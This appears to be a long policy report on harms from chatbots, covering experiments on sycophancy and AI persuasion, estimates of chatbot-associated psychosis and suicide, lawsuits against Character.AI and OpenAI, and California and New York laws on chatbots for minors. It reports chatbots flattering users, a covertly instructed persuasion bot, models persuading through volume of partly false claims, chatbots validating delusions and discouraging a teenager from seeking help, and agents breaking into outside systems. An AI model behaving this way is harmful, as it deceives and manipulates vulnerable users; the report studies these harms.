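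Developers seem to have made the most progress against sycophancy on questions that have a right answer. Sycophancy is also easiest to detect there, because a tester can check whether the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Testers have no such check when a user asks about a quarrel or shows off a poem, and the growth of praise that follows users' preferences gives little reason to think that newer models have stopped flattering them.

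### Open and hidden persuasion

Chatbots can also change people's minds, and in open argument they now do it better than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly help.

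The AI models lost this advantage when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

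Few people can weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, especially if they can't tell which are false. A chatbot that tries to persuade people this way falls somewhere between argument and manipulation, even though it gives them reasons, as ordinary persuasion does, and is open about which side it is on.

AI persuasion also affects behaviour. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a professional fundraiser. The model raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers by 7p, compared with a conversation about something else. But most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When people made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, the earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

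Hidden persuasion in everyday use has been much weaker. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the features of a commercial assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

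The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect from the hidden argument, about a tenth the size of the open one. Timing explains part of the difference, because the researchers measured the open effect within minutes, and Hackenburg's results suggest that much of it would have faded.

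Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people whose habits gave it more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations and were no more persuaded, so a passing remark in a conversation about something else is evidently a weak way to persuade someone.

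Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to continue using it, although they trusted it as much as before and did not measurably use it less. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have a large effect, which would make it easier to catch. However, they gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, as a determined company could.

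### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Hidden persuasion failed on basic income, but this is less reassuring about personal advice, because a hidden slant can work when the conversation is already about the subject. During the four weeks before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly favoured social media with some users and gave both sides to the rest. The slanted version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the later effect on basic income, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

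The shortage of opportunities that limited Velez's chatbot doesn't apply to personal advice, companion apps or shopping agents. A man who asks a chatbot about his brother has raised the subject himself, and if the chatbot tends to agree with him, that bias affects every reply. A companion app has an opportunity whenever a user says goodbye, and a shopping agent has one whenever its user wants to buy something.

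Ordinary life offers other protection against flattery. Cheng's participants reported their intentions immediately after one conversation, before they had slept on it or talked to a blunt friend. Ibrahim's participants were flattered for three weeks while still seeing their usual company, and the harm to their satisfaction with social life was a fifth of a point. Ibrahim's result is probably a better guide to the average user than Cheng's figures, though it is little guide to the effect on someone who has no blunt friends. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out whether those who were flattered apologised less or whether their relationships suffered.

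## How common is serious harm, and who is liable for it?

Delusions, suicidal crises and deaths are too rare to measure in an experiment with a few thousand people. The evidence about them comes from operators' own counts, medical records and the accounts of users and their families, some of whom have gone to court.

### What OpenAI counted

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often involving delusions (false beliefs held despite the evidence), and mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional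 attachment. Some users belonged to more than one group.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cautions that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the figures.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could greatly change its estimates, because a detector for something rare tends to produce many false alarms. Suppose that 0.02% of users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would flag about 0.07% of users, which matches OpenAI's estimate, but nearly three-quarters of those flags would be false alarms. A detector that missed most real cases could also flag 0.07% of users, and the true share would then be higher. OpenAI's announcement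 gives no error rates for its detector.

The figures also don't distinguish between people ChatGPT helped and people it made worse. Someone who describes a delusion and gets a sensible reply counts the same as someone whose delusion the chatbot confirms. OpenAI said its updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often in these conversations, but it didn't say how often the model had fallen short before.

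ChatGPT has grown since then. At the same rate, a billion users would include 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, though both the model and its users have changed. A later study of conversations with Claude measured something closer to harm. According to Futurism, it found severe "reality distortion potential", meaning a serious risk that the conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe problems of this general kind became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers judged the risk from the conversations alone and did not follow users to see whether harm occurred.

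### Compared with what?

Even an exact count of distressed users wouldn't show how many were distressed because of a chatbot. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300 worldwide, so 800 million people chosen at random would include about 2.7 million who have it. If a fifth of them mentioned their symptoms to ChatGPT in a given week, they would account for nearly all of OpenAI's 560,000.

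To estimate the harm, we would need to know how many people would have been unwell anyway:

extra cases = (rate among users − rate among similar non-users) × number of users

Suppose that 70 in every 100,000 users were unwell in a given week, compared with 65 in every 100,000 similar people who didn't use ChatGPT. ChatGPT would be responsible for about 40,000 of the 560,000 cases. If the rate among non-users were 75, ChatGPT would be preventing more illness than it caused. OpenAI can't calculate the rate for non-users from its own data because it has no conversations with them to scan.

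Finding similar people to compare is also difficult. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a screening questionnaire to identify those at elevated risk of psychosis. Among people who had used AI chatbots, 22% of the elevated-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. As with loneliness, the link could run in either direction, so comparing heavy users with light ones can't show whether heavy use causes harm.

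### Delusions in the clinic

"AI psychosis" is the popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during intensive chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't imply that the chatbot was the cause. They note that most reported cases involve delusions without the other usual symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations. Typically the person starts with everyday questions, and unusual beliefs grow as the chatbot affirms them. Common delusions are that the user has a spiritual mission, that the AI is conscious or godlike, and that it returns the user's love.

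The largest collection of cases comes from a support group, the Human Line Project, which invited people to report harm to themselves or to someone they knew. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. A third of all the reports mentioned a relationship breaking down, 17% mentioned a job loss, and four reports described a death by suicide.

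These reports can show what such cases look like but not how common they are, because people chose to come forward. The clinicians also agreed only moderately on which of the brief accounts described delusions. Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. That timing fits the theory that updates making OpenAI's chatbot more flattering were to blame, but chatbot use was also growing then, and press coverage of AI psychosis that summer may have led people to connect a recent illness with a chatbot.

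Medical records don't depend on people volunteering their stories, but they contain only what patients told staff and staff wrote down. Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. In 38 cases, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the patient's illness, most often by reinforcing delusions. The records also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes the 38 cases are only "the tip of the iceberg", because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots.

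Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American hospital system between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. In 18 of them, the chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms the patient already had. Only three appeared to have been healthy until the chatbot set off their symptoms.

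Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients with psychosis who used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in an illness may be especially vulnerable. Staff may also look harder for a trigger when a patient first falls ill.

Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's figures, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But their figure is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages, so the resemblance is a coincidence.

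*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post, uses a reader survey to estimate that between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000 develops AI psychosis each year, depending on how strictly one defines it. A blog's readers are not a representative sample, but this is one of the few attempts to estimate new cases in the general population. The available rates measure such different things that we can't average or rank them.

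| Source | What it counted | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, whatever the cause | 70 |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients whose illness a chatbot may have worsened, over almost three years | 70 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use, over more than three years | 13 |
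| Astral Codex Ten | People who develop AI psychosis in a year | 1 to 10 |

Individual cases usually have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose drug use had brought on a manic episode. A chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. It probably harmed him, even though it wasn't the main cause of his illness.

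### What would show cause

A more convincing study would follow people from before they began using chatbots heavily and compare them with others who had the same earlier risk of mental illness. It would need to be very large because new psychotic disorders are rare, at about 27 per 100,000 people a year based on research from many countries. If heavy chatbot use raised that rate by a fifth, to about 32, researchers would need to follow roughly 1.6 million heavy users and 1.6 million other people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

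National health registers cover enough people but don't record chatbot use, while operators know how people use their chatbots but don't have users' diagnoses. An operator could still learn a good deal on its own by releasing a safer version to a random half of its users a few months early and comparing how many people in each half later showed signs of a crisis. Its system for detecting these signs would make mistakes, but they would be similar in both groups, so a large difference would be hard to attribute to those mistakes.

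Researchers have used existing surveys to imitate a randomised trial of AI and depression by comparing people who used AI often with people who were similar at the start but used it less. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* reports that people who used AI several times a week or more did not become more depressed. This is reassuring about most adults, but the researchers said that vulnerable groups still need monitoring, and a study of average depression can't be used to estimate the risk of rare delusions.

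Chat logs could help establish the order of events in individual cases. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a project there that is looking for patterns in patients' logs that might predict a crisis. If a patient's sleep and beliefs were already changing before the long conversations began, the illness may have caused the chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues also want regulators to collect reports of harm, as they do for the side effects of medicines. These reports wouldn't prove cause either, but researchers would know to investigate a new model if reports rose suddenly after its release.

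### What a claimant has to prove

Families are already suing, so courts can't wait for this research. American claimants usually combine claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn. A negligence claim alleges that the company didn't take reasonable care. A defective design claim alleges that the product itself was unsafe, and in many states the claimant must show that a safer design was feasible and worth its cost. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company didn't warn users of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that they would not have recognised.

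All of these theories require the claimant to show that the company's fault caused the harm, usually to the standard of "more likely than not". In California, where much of the litigation is taking place, the fault must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, which allows for other causes. The harm must also have been foreseeable. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not responsible, but they make exceptions for those with a special duty to protect the person, such as a psychiatric hospital. A chatbot operator has no custody of its users, but it may hold a more detailed record of their state of mind than anyone else does.

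Population studies would help a claimant less than one might expect. If using a product multiplies the risk of an illness by R, then, under simple assumptions, the chance that a particular user's illness is due to the product is

(R − 1) / R

The chance that the product caused a particular user's illness exceeds 50% only if the product more than doubles the risk. If heavy chatbot use raised the risk of psychosis by a fifth, that chance would be only about 17%. Thousands of people could have fallen ill because of the chatbot, yet none of them could prove it from statistics alone.

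Claimants in chatbot cases have better evidence about individuals than people who blame their illness on a polluted river. The logs record what the user told the chatbot, when, and how it replied. If a user mentioned a plan to ask his mother for help and the chatbot discouraged it, a jury can judge whether that mattered without knowing the value of R. But logs can mislead, because they omit what happened to the person away from the screen.

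### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which operates Character.AI, in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February at age 14. She alleged that he had become romantically attached to one of the service's chatbots and increasingly isolated, and that the company had marketed a "dangerous and untested" product without adequate safeguards. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology. Character Technologies said it took safety seriously and had added protections for younger users. Google said it had not designed or managed the app.

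The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, which users have a right to receive. They had some precedent, because American courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed suicides on a song and on a role-playing game. But a songwriter means something by the lyrics, whereas a language model calculates each word, and nobody at the company knows in advance what it will be.

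In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. She also let claims against Google proceed, so a company that helps build a chatbot may be liable for it even if another company operates it.

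The ruling was important because it got a chatbot case past the stage at which many suits against technology companies end, but it decided only that the claims could go forward. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury considered whether the chatbot had caused the death of Garcia's son, and no higher court reviewed the ruling on speech, which other judges are free to reject.

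### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. They allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages without anyone acting on them, and that the company had earlier removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide. Proving that OpenAI removed this safeguard will help them show that a safer design was feasible, since the company had already used one.

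OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it argued that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had told people close to him but said they ignored him. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had broken the terms of use and got around safeguards by claiming his questions were about a fictional character.

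The evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts is probably OpenAI's strongest point, because it bears directly on causation. But under the substantial-factor test, the Raines don't have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause. The misuse argument seems weaker, because product law generally expects companies to guard against foreseeable misuse, and a teenager saying his question is for a story is easy to foresee. The 100 referrals support both sides, because they show that safeguards were working but also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

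Evidence of carelessness elsewhere at OpenAI may not help the Raines much. The company's best-documented failure, the late April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, came two weeks after Adam's death, so it can't have contributed to it. Altman's criticism also seems to cover the late-March version, which could be more relevant.

The case was still undecided in late 2026, and many similar suits had followed. In June, a mother alleged that ChatGPT's design had led to her daughter's death, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the organisation had already filed a dozen complaints and a California court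 is handling many of them in one coordinated proceeding.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgment on the coordinated cases, because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. This request is fair, because a complaint gives one side's account and quotes the parts of a chat log that suit the claimant.

### Lessons from social media cases

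People suing chatbot companies borrow heavily from suits over addictive social media. The social media companies relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of hundreds of those suits, ruled on the disputed features one by one. She let claims proceed over weak parental controls and needlessly complicated account deletion, but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and recommendations designed to keep people scrolling.

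Section 230 should protect chatbot companies less than platforms that host users' posts, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model and not from another user, though courts have yet to settle this. However, the line between design and speech may be harder to draw for chatbots. A missing age check is clearly design, but when a companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", the message is both speech and a design feature that keeps the user there, and a judge could reasonably treat it as either.

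In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps. The plaintiff was a young woman who said she had been addicted to the apps since childhood. Jurors were evidently willing to treat a design that encourages compulsive use as a cause of psychological harm, even though other things in her life could have explained the harm. The verdict should encourage people suing chatbot companies, though it does not bind other courts.

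### The attorneys general

US state attorneys general can sue companies on the public's behalf. Au Yeung and colleagues report that the attorneys general's national association wrote to leading AI companies in December 2025, saying that "sycophantic and delusional" output endangered the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. Bernard and Hendrix trace many of the arguments to the states' claims against Meta, which Meta settled that August.

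The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, assisted with violence and suicide, and given dangerous medical advice. They cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

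These suits avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. Under most state consumer protection laws, an attorney general has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that they caused a particular death. The states will therefore need to compare what OpenAI promised with what it knew, and internal documents can show that much more clearly than why someone fell ill. The allegation that OpenAI set out to create dependence will be harder to prove. The company did weigh daily return rates when it launched the April 2025 update, but that doesn't show it wanted people to be unable to stop.

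Nine state courts will now consider similar claims in parallel and may reach different conclusions. A company that loses in one state may change its product everywhere, since maintaining a separate chatbot for that state would be inconvenient.

### What lawsuits can and can't do

Lawsuits can compensate families for deaths that have already happened, whereas a new law usually applies only to future conduct. Lawsuits can also uncover facts that legislators wouldn't have known to ask for. During discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A law might require a company to publish its safety policy, but discovery could turn up messages in which staff debated whether to follow it. The public knows about the arguments inside OpenAI largely from employees who chose to talk to journalists, but a court can require others to testify.

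Discovery also works against families. OpenAI asked the Raines for videos of Adam's memorial services and a list of the people who attended. Their lawyer called the request "despicable", while OpenAI has said it seeks only relevant information. Such requests may discourage other families from suing. Judges also often let companies keep the documents they hand over confidential, so the public may never learn what those documents show unless the case goes to trial.

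Few cases reach a verdict. Garcia's was settled after about 15 months, and the Raines' had gone on as long without a verdict by late 2026. By then, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, the model their son used. A settlement can bring a bereaved family money sooner and spare them a trial, but a confidential one sets no precedent, and other users learn nothing from it about the product. Legislatures can sometimes respond to a case before the courts decide it, and one law is already named after Adam Raine.

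Liability can also discourage companies from being open about problems. The October complaints use OpenAI's own admissions about AI agents that broke into outside computer systems. If companies find that every disclosure is used against them in a lawsuit, they may publish less, and outsiders would lose figures that only an operator can produce, such as the 0.07%. A statute can reduce this problem by requiring every company to disclose.

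Lawsuits are least suited to small harms that affect many people. Suppose a flattering chatbot harms 100 million users, each of whom would pay $5 to avoid the harm. The total is $500 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5, and negligence law rarely compensates someone for becoming slightly lonelier. A class action combines many small claims into one suit, but its members need to have enough in common, and a chatbot has a different conversation with each of them. A company may therefore expect to pay for only a small share of the harm it causes, too little to make a profitable but harmful design not worthwhile.

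The threat of liability gives companies more reason to build some safeguards than others. A death leaves a chat log and a family with the right to sue, so companies have good reason to detect suicidal users. They have much less reason to make their chatbots less flattering when users describe their quarrels. Attorneys general could pursue such harms if a company had made misleading promises about them, but it would be hard to sue a company for weakening its users' friendships if it had promised nothing about them.

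## What do US state laws require of chatbot companies?

A statute can set rules for companies in advance, even for harms too small for anyone to sue over. The first American chatbot laws, in 2025, required operators to tell users they were talking to a machine and to have a plan for users in crisis, but did little to regulate the chatbot's design. In 2026 California and New York went much further for minors, with rules on flattery, memory and simulated emotion.

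Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy.

### Notices and crisis protocols

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, according to Pluribus News, and did so through its 2025 budget. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* sets out the duties, which began on 5 November 2025. At the start of a session and every three hours after that, operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI. They must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directing the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general enforces the law, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention, WSHU (2025) reports. The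 duties apply to users of every age.

The California Legislature followed with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires a notice that the chatbot is not human only where a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for one. An operator may not let its companion chatbot talk to users without a crisis protocol, and it must publish the protocol's details on its website. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

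Unlike New York's law, California's SB 243 requires operators to report to the state and lets anyone injured by a violation sue. The reports go each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from them online. People who sue can recover $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The reports should make the public less dependent on figures that companies choose to release, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. But the reports' counts of crisis referrals can't show whether the referrals helped.

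An operator could obey both laws and still release something like the April 2025 ChatGPT update. Neither law prohibits a chatbot from flattering adults or urging them to act on impulse, as long as the operator gives them the required notices and has a working crisis protocol.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill that autumn, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that such broad restrictions could end up banning minors from using the products altogether.

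### What twelve states had agreed on by September 2026

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve companion chatbot laws that states had passed by the start of September. The Virginia commission's count of 16 states was for chatbot laws more generally. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

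All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a crisis protocol. They differ on most other points.

| Issue | Usual rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several conversations | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation |
| Business and narrow-purpose chatbots | Exempt | Hawaii has no exemption |
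| Extra duties towards minors | Yes | None in Rhode Island or in New York's 2025 law |
| When a user counts as a minor | The operator knows, or has reason to know | Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate age, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content |
| Chatbots that claim to be human | Several states prohibit this with minors | Washington prohibits it with everyone |
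| Users who remain in crisis | A referral is enough | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to escalate repeated or severe cases |

Laws with extra duties towards minors usually require companies to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, rewards for using the chatbot more, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. Several states also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Colorado extends this ban to other licensed professions, including dietitians and lawyers.

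Terms such as "reasonable measures" leave much for regulators to define. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules for the state's law on 11 August, and Tobey and colleagues expect that the rules may shape how the state enforces it.

Connecticut took a different approach, close to the one Newsom had vetoed. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues note that the list of these interactions is longer than in other states and includes offering mental health services, with a few narrow exceptions.

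In Connecticut, a company may have to withdraw its chatbot from minors if a harmful reply is reasonably foreseeable, however hard it tried to prevent one. Elsewhere, it can defend itself by showing that it tried hard. A language model can produce almost any reply if a user is persistent enough, so the Connecticut law's effect depends mostly on how courts read "reasonably foreseeable". If they read it broadly, few companies could safely offer these chatbots to minors. A company can hardly call a failure unforeseeable if its own tests found it, but it can still be responsible for failures it should have found, even if it never tested for them.

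### California's Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 39 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law replaces SB 243's rules for known minors, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 (text in CalMatters, 2026). It sets no delayed date for removing the old rules, so they appear to end in January 2027, six months before most of the new ones begin.

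SB 1119 first requires chatbot operators to either determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. To determine ages, operators must rely on the age-bracket signal that another California law requires operating systems and app stores to send to apps. If that signal doesn't establish a user's age bracket, they must use the age checks in California's law on addictive social media feeds.

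Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that lets minors use its chatbots must assess the risks to them and take reasonable steps to reduce any it finds. The assessment must include foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. If the operator relies only on publicly available benchmarks, it must explain why. Such a rule might have mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a launch. But a company might argue that a change to a chatbot's personality is not a "substantial modification", which the law defines as an update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance.

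Several settings then apply to minors by default, and only a parent can change them:

- A session can last no longer than an hour, and total use no more than two hours a day.
- Push notifications are off.
- The chatbot does not carry information from old conversations into new ones, though the rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17.

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place, so a 17-year-old in that position can use the chatbot for only two hours a day until he turns 18. This will frustrate some teenagers with good reasons to use it for longer, but an exception for children without a linked parent would have been easy to exploit.

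Parents may not hear about a crisis. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a direct connection to a helpline, or do both. It may not notify a parent if this would put the child in serious danger. If a child's conversations show that serious self-harm has already happened, the operator must tell a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which should help families who sue.

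The part of the law closest to the experiments on flattery and manipulation lists 14 things that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing with a child. These include discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to come back often, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Begging a user not to leave when they say goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues recorded on companion apps, would probably fall under several of these.

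Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. These penalties partly fill the gap that lawsuits leave for small, widespread harms. If an operator carelessly left push notifications on for 10,000 children, prosecutors could seek up to $50 million without proving that any child was seriously harmed.

Families have narrower rights. They can sue over the defaults, the crisis protocol and the list of 14, but not over a poor risk assessment. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Earlier versions of the bill would have let families seek punitive damages and given operators a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk. Legislators removed both provisions but kept a requirement for independent audits, which large operators must begin by 2029.

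### New York's twelve features

New York's second law, S9051B, covers much of the same behaviour but is structured differently. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to anyone under 18. A feature is unsafe if it produces the listed behaviour "at any point" in a conversation.

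Four of the twelve cover sexually explicit material; promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is a machine; and anything similar that the attorney general adds by regulation. The other eight overlap with California's rules but often go further.

| Behaviour towards a minor | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | No flattery or sycophancy |
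| Human qualities | Reasonable measures against claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | No suggestion that it is a human or living character, or that it feels human emotions |
| Relationships | Reasonable measures against romantic interest and claims of a special bond | No suggestion of a personal or professional relationship, or of being an authority figure |
| Opinions | No specific rule | No output framed as its own opinion, or as an emotional appeal |
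| The child's feelings | Reasonable measures against encouraging reliance for emotional support | No unprompted questions or remarks about them |
| Memory | Off by default, except for safety and some other purposes | No use of health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Secrecy | Reasonable measures against encouraging a child to hide his use | No encouragement of secrecy, isolation or avoiding help |
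| Engagement | Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks | No output that puts engagement ahead of safety guardrails |

Some of New York's rules prohibit uses that many parents would welcome. A pupil studying *Treasure Island* could not interview a chatbot playing Long John Silver, because the role suggests a fictional human character. A program also could not introduce itself as a child's maths tutor, because that implies a professional relationship.

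The January version of New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) was stricter than the final law in some ways and milder in others. It would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to harm himself and he did so, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. This would have spared families much of the difficulty of proving causation. The final law has neither the presumption nor the private lawsuits, but it is stricter on flattery. The January version prohibited flattery only where the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, and the final law has no such limit.

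### One allergy, two laws

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum devised a case like this one to test New York's law: a nine-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts, then asks it on Tuesday about a chocolate bar that contains them.

In New York, the chatbot may not use what she said on Monday about her allergy, because it is information about her physical health from an earlier session and the law has no exception for safety. The chatbot can still tell her that the bar contains peanuts, as it could tell any child who asked. It can also ask whether she has any allergies, because that isn't a question about her emotions. Both are weaker than a warning addressed to her, since a nine-year-old may not read a general warning to the end.

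In California, a chatbot's memory is off by default for a child her age, but the definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". The operator can therefore keep the allergy on file and warn her. It is less clear whether the operator has to. It must assess the risk of physical harm, and if it finds that the chatbot might recommend foods that children are allergic to, it must take reasonable steps against that risk. Telling every child about common allergens might be enough.

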